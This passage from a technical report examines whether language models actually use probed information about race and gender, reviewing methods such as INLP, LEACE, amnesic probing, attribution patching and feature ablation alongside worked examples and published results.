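A probe for race might respond to African American English because the dialect differs from standard English in formality. Tests on informal standard English, with slang and spelling mistakes, would show whether any departure from formal writing moves the probe towards "Black". If so, the probe's response to African American English is not specific to race.

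## Whether the model uses the information that remains

A probe can pass every test described so far and still detect something that has no effect on the model's output. Lexical controls narrow down what information the hidden states contain. Researchers test whether the model uses this information by changing the hidden states and measuring how the output changes. A version of the group-word problem also affects these experiments, because the direction a probe finds may partly be the direction of a group word.

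### Information a model carries without needing it

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small neural networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They made versions of the training data in which one grammatical property never varied. In one version every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed these networks for the property and compared them with networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The table gives the probes' accuracy for one type of network. Chance accuracy is 50%.

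| Property | Trained on ordinary data | Trained on data where the property never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The networks encoded each property about equally well whether or not it could have helped them in training.

This signal remained after a lexical control. The words that indicate the property in the probe's test sentences did not occur in its training sentences, so the probe could not have memorised them. Much of the signal was still lexical. A network that only adds up word vectors scored 82.4% on tense when its vectors started from pretrained values, but 61.3% when they started from random ones. The pretrained vectors for past-tense verbs probably have something in common, which lets a probe recognise new ones, as with "pension" and "annuity" earlier.

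Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task that depended only on the first letters of two strings of a's and b's, and inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance, although accuracy was lower in networks with fewer units. Spare capacity may therefore be enough for a network to carry information irrelevant to its task.

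These networks are far smaller than current language models, but the same thing could easily happen with social attributes. A model that learns to predict all kinds of text may represent a writer's gender because this helps it predict some of them, but its answer to a question about tax might not depend on gender at all.

### Removing a direction, step by step

If a model uses a property, removing that property from its hidden states should change its output. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It works as follows for a property with two values.

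1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states. Its weights, w, define a direction.
2. Remove that direction from every hidden state h by computing h′ = h − [(w·h)/(w·w)] w. The weighted sum w·h′ is now 0 for every text, so the classifier gives every text the same answer.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited states and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when no new classifier does better than always naming the most common label.

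Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the sentence names group A and −1 if it names group B. The second is 1 if the sentence mentions a certain trait and −1 if it doesn't. Both help predict the stereotype label, and a probe has learned the weights w = (0.8, 0.6).

| Sentence | Hidden state | w·h | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names A, mentions the trait | (1, 1) | 1.4 | (−0.12, 0.16) |
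| Names A, no trait | (1, −1) | 0.2 | (0.84, −1.12) |
| Names B, mentions the trait | (−1, 1) | −0.2 | (−0.84, 1.12) |
| Names B, no trait | (−1, −1) | −1.4 | (0.12, −0.16) |

After one round, all four states lie on a single line. The second number is still positive for both sentences that mention the trait, so a new classifier can detect the trait with above-chance accuracy. Removing that classifier's direction as well moves every state to (0, 0), so no information remains. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so each round removes a much smaller share of them.

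Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors that lean male or female. A linear classifier told the two apart perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, because INLP removes only what a linear classifier can use.

They also compared the directions the method learned with directions based on group words. A linear classifier still reached 80.7% accuracy after they removed the differences between ten pairs such as "woman" and "man", but only 54.4% after they removed ten learned directions. Much of the gender information in these vectors therefore lies outside the directions that obvious group words define.

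A test on the *Bias in Bios* biographies allows a comparison between INLP and deleting words. Occupation classifiers recognise some professions more reliably for one gender, and the size of this gap correlates with the share of women in the profession. With averaged word vectors, the correlation was 0.71 when names and pronouns were deleted from the biographies. INLP left those words in the text and lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.43. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 78.1% to 73.0%, so some of the improvement came from removing information that was useful for predicting occupation.

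### What LEACE guarantees

INLP can take dozens of rounds, and each round removes more of the hidden state. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, a 2022 follow-up, found that a single well-chosen projection removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the other word vectors less. *LEACE* (2023) then derived the smallest edit that prevents a linear classifier from recovering the attribute.

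The derivation starts from the average hidden state of each class. A linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score at that class's average state. If all classes have the same average, no linear classifier can achieve a lower log loss than a constant guess, and the same is true of any other convex loss. The converse also holds, so equal averages are exactly what an eraser needs to produce. LEACE does this with

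r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ),

where μ is the overall average. W rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that correlates with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Among all edits of the form "matrix times h plus a constant" that equalise the averages, this one changes the hidden states least in mean squared distance. For a property with two values, it removes only one direction.

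The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear. It also does not cover every measure of success. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the two classes with an AUC above 0.5. Suppose 90% of class A have a score of 1 and the rest have −9, while class B has the same distribution with the signs reversed. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression does no better than guessing. Yet a cut-off at zero classifies 90% of cases correctly, and the AUC is 0.81.

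### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether BERT relies on grammatical information when it predicts words. They removed a property from the last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Because any large edit can make predictions worse, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison, much as researchers delete random words to check the effect of masking.

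They ran the test in two settings. In one, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. In the other, the "masked" setting, a placeholder replaced that word, as in BERT's training. This masking is unrelated to the masking of group words.

| Property | Probe accuracy, word visible | Word visible: property removed | Word visible: random directions removed | Word hidden: property removed | Word hidden: random directions removed |
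|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 56.9% | 57.5% |

Before any removal, BERT correctly predicted about 94% of visible words and 57% of hidden ones. Removing part-of-speech information lowered its accuracy far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT uses that information. A probe could also tell where phrases start with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer, but removing that information had almost no effect on BERT's accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal.

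A model may have used a property in earlier layers even if removing it from the last layer has no effect. When Elazar and colleagues removed phrase-start information from earlier layers, predictions of hidden words suffered most at layers 5 and 7, although the effect was small. For part of speech, layer 11 mattered most when the word was visible, but layers around the third and the last mattered most when it was hidden. Elazar and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes between these settings, because INLP removed a different number of directions in each. Still, the difference is a reason to run a removal test on the kind of text the claim is about, since a model might use different information when a text names a group than when it only implies one.

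The choice of eraser also affects the results. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech test with visible words. INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and did the most damage at layer 11. *LEACE* also tested the effect of removing part of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older eraser, while random removal had no effect. Compared with LEACE, the older eraser would have more than doubled the estimated importance of part of speech.

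### Removing too little

Before interpreting a change in behaviour, researchers need to check that the property has gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed how misleading a weak check can be. They trained networks on tweets to predict sentiment, or whether a tweet mentioned another user. At the same time, they trained a second network, the adversary, to predict a demographic attribute from the first network's hidden state, and adjusted the first network to make the adversary fail.

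The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, so the attribute seemed to be gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the first network and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary.

| Task and attribute | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| User mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
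| User mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| User mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The new classifier performed better than chance in every case, and adversarial training had removed very little of the information about gender and age. The race labels came from a model that used a tweet's words and location, so they distinguish African American English from standard English rather than identify the writer's race.

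Part of the leak was lexical. Elazar and Goldberg collected tweets that at least nine of ten new classifiers labelled correctly and found that these tweets used rarer words than tweets on which the classifiers disagreed. They suggest that rare words typical of one group appeared too few times for the adversarial training to change their vectors. But when they built networks from parts of a leaky network and a better-protected one, most of the leak came from the part that combines words into a sentence, so fixing the word vectors alone would not have solved the problem.

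### Removing too much

Removing a property can also delete other information. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that a trained probe gave some weight to other features even in a setting as favourable as possible to using only the intended property. Training rewards correct predictions, so the probe will use any feature that helps, and removing the probe's direction affects those features too.

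In the two-number example above, the stereotype probe's weight is 0.8 on the group's name and 0.6 on the trait. For a sentence that names A and mentions the trait, removing the probe's direction changes the number for the name from 1 to −0.12 and the number for the trait from 1 to 0.16. If the model's answer then becomes less stereotypical, that could be because the model no longer represents the trait, or because it no longer represents which group the sentence is about. The experiment was meant to test whether the model uses the information the probe found, but it has the same confound as the probe's score.

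Adding a probe's direction has the same problem as removing it, which may explain why Gemma repeated "son" when Neplenbroek and colleagues steered it towards "male".

A better experiment estimates the group-word direction separately, for example from neutral sentences that differ only in the group they name. If g is that direction with length 1, the rest of the probe's direction is

w_rest = w − (w·g) g.

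In the example, g = (1, 0) and w_rest = (0, 0.6). Removing w_rest turns (1, 1) into (1, 0), which deletes the trait but keeps the group's name. The researcher can compare the effects of removing w, g, w_rest and a random direction. If removing g changes the output as much as removing w, the group's name may explain the whole effect. If removing w_rest also changes the output, the probe found something besides the name that the model uses.

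This comparison is limited because a single group-word direction may miss much of what the model represents about a group, as the ten word pairs did for gender. Removing g also has the same drawback as masking, since it removes the group that the stereotype is about. Balancing the group words when training the probe partly avoids these problems, because g is then less useful for the probe's predictions.

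### Where stereotypes are readable and where they affect the answer

Tumurchuluun and colleagues compared probing with a measure of influence in three models and four languages. Their probes distinguish a question followed by the correct answer from the same question followed by the stereotype-consistent answer.

For influence, they used attribution patching, which estimates how much the output would change if one hidden state replaced another. They ran the model on a "clean" input, which should lead to the correct answer, and a "corrupted" one, which should lead to a stereotyped answer. At each layer,

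attribution ≈ (gradient of m) · (a_clean − a_corrupted),

where a is the hidden state and m is the model's preference for the correct option over its closest rival. The gradient measures how sensitive m is to small changes in a during the corrupted run.

| Model | Layers | Highest probe macro-F1 | Distance from probe peak to attribution peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.845 | 53% of the model's depth |
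| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 0.899 | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.894 | 36% |

The probes did best at layer 15 in Llama and between layers 21 and 23 in the other two models. Attribution peaked at the final layer in all three.

That last result makes the distances less informative than they look. A model computes its answer directly from the final hidden state. Anything that affects the answer has to be present there, so a late attribution peak is likely for almost any property. With that peak fixed at the end, the distance mainly shows how early the probe peaks. It does not show that the model ignores the information in the middle layers. In Llama, attribution was already detectable at layer 11, before the probe reached its best score. The methods also use different comparisons, since the probe's inputs differ in the answer, while the attribution inputs differ in the context or in the answer they should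 produce.

#### Do the answer pairs differ in group words?

In the grandfather and grandson item described earlier, the answer word alone can give away the label. The study has no text-only baseline, and its random-label probes cannot rule out this shortcut. The scores at different depths are some indirect evidence against it. If the probes relied on the answer word, they should have done well in the earliest layers, where word identity is easiest to read, but they stayed near chance until about layer 8. Mean pooling may have lowered the early scores by diluting a single word in a long text, but a simple group-word shortcut is probably not the main explanation.

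Another shortcut, detecting wrong answers, fits the pattern better. Tumurchuluun and colleagues chose contexts that contradict the stereotype, so the stereotype-consistent answer is always wrong. A probe could therefore tell the two versions apart by detecting that the answer conflicts with the context. The model must combine words to represent this conflict, so the signal would emerge in later layers. Adding contexts in which the stereotyped answer is correct would distinguish the two explanations, because only a probe that detects stereotypes would still pick out that answer.

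#### Removing individual features

The researchers also changed the hidden states directly using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of many features, ideally with only a few active. They selected the features whose activation differed most between the stereotype-consistent answer and the alternative. They then set these features to zero one at a time and measured bias on SHADES, a separate multilingual set of stereotypes.

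The researchers selected features by comparing words such as "grandfather" and "grandson", which favoured features for group words. Of the 139 selected features that already had a description, 123 matched the social category they were selected for. These included features for gendered pronouns, for nouns such as "women" and "men", and for family roles. Removing the selected features is therefore close to removing g in the earlier example.

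Removing features reduced average bias by 0.055 with one set of autoencoders for Llama and by 0.016 with the set for Gemma, but hardly changed it with two multilingual sets. For disability, it increased bias by 0.280 with the first set and reduced it by 0.090 with the second. Significant reductions made up 9.6% of the tests with the first set but only 1.8% to 4.3% with the others. Chance would produce about 2.5% if the tests were two-sided at the usual 5% level. So these features affect stereotyped output in at least one case, but neither a feature's meaning nor its layer was a useful guide to whether removing it would reduce bias.

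### Weak representation of race, strong bias

A model with no readable representation of race may still be racially biased. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that suggests this. The study compared Llama 3 base models with versions that had gone through alignment, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful output.

One set of prompts asked whether the model agreed that, for example, black is more related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Another set, which didn't mention stereotypes, asked it to assign "black" and "white" to the two objects. An unbiased model should pair "black" with the negative word in about 50% of these implicit tests.

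| Llama 3 70B | Explicit statements: biased answers | Implicit tests: "black" paired with the negative word |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 49.6% | 64.1% |
| Aligned | 8.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment nearly eliminated explicit bias but made the implicit associations much stronger. To find out why, the researchers took the hidden states of "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts in the smaller 8B models and inserted them into a question about whether a word refers to race or colour. The score is the change in the probability of "colour" minus the change in the probability of "race", so a positive score means the states shifted the answer towards colour. It was 0.188 in the aligned model and −0.022 in the base model. Names typical of Black and white Americans gave −0.345 in the aligned model, so it could still represent race when the context was clear.

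This method is not a trained probe, and a low score does not prove that information about race was absent. But Sun and colleagues also intervened by replacing the hidden states of "black" and "white" with states from the phrase "Race: black and white". This reduced implicit bias in the aligned 8B model from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treat the two words as racial terms reduced bias to 42.4%. The researchers suggest that representing race activates the model's safety training, which then suppresses the stereotype.

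The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence for that explanation, because many of the examples discuss racial disparities and could have directly taught the model to avoid stereotypes. Replacing the hidden states is a cleaner test, but it needs a comparison with states from a phrase about colour, because any replacement might weaken the association.

The implicit tests also may not measure racial bias. If the aligned model treats "black" as a colour, its answers may reflect the colour's association with death and danger. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. When they used names instead of the word "black", the aligned 70B model paired the Black names with the negative word in only 38.5% of cases.

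Most lists of group words include "Black", but in these prompts the aligned model mostly represented it as a colour. A probe for race might score low on the same prompts, and a researcher who used that score as a measure of bias would miss the 91.4%.
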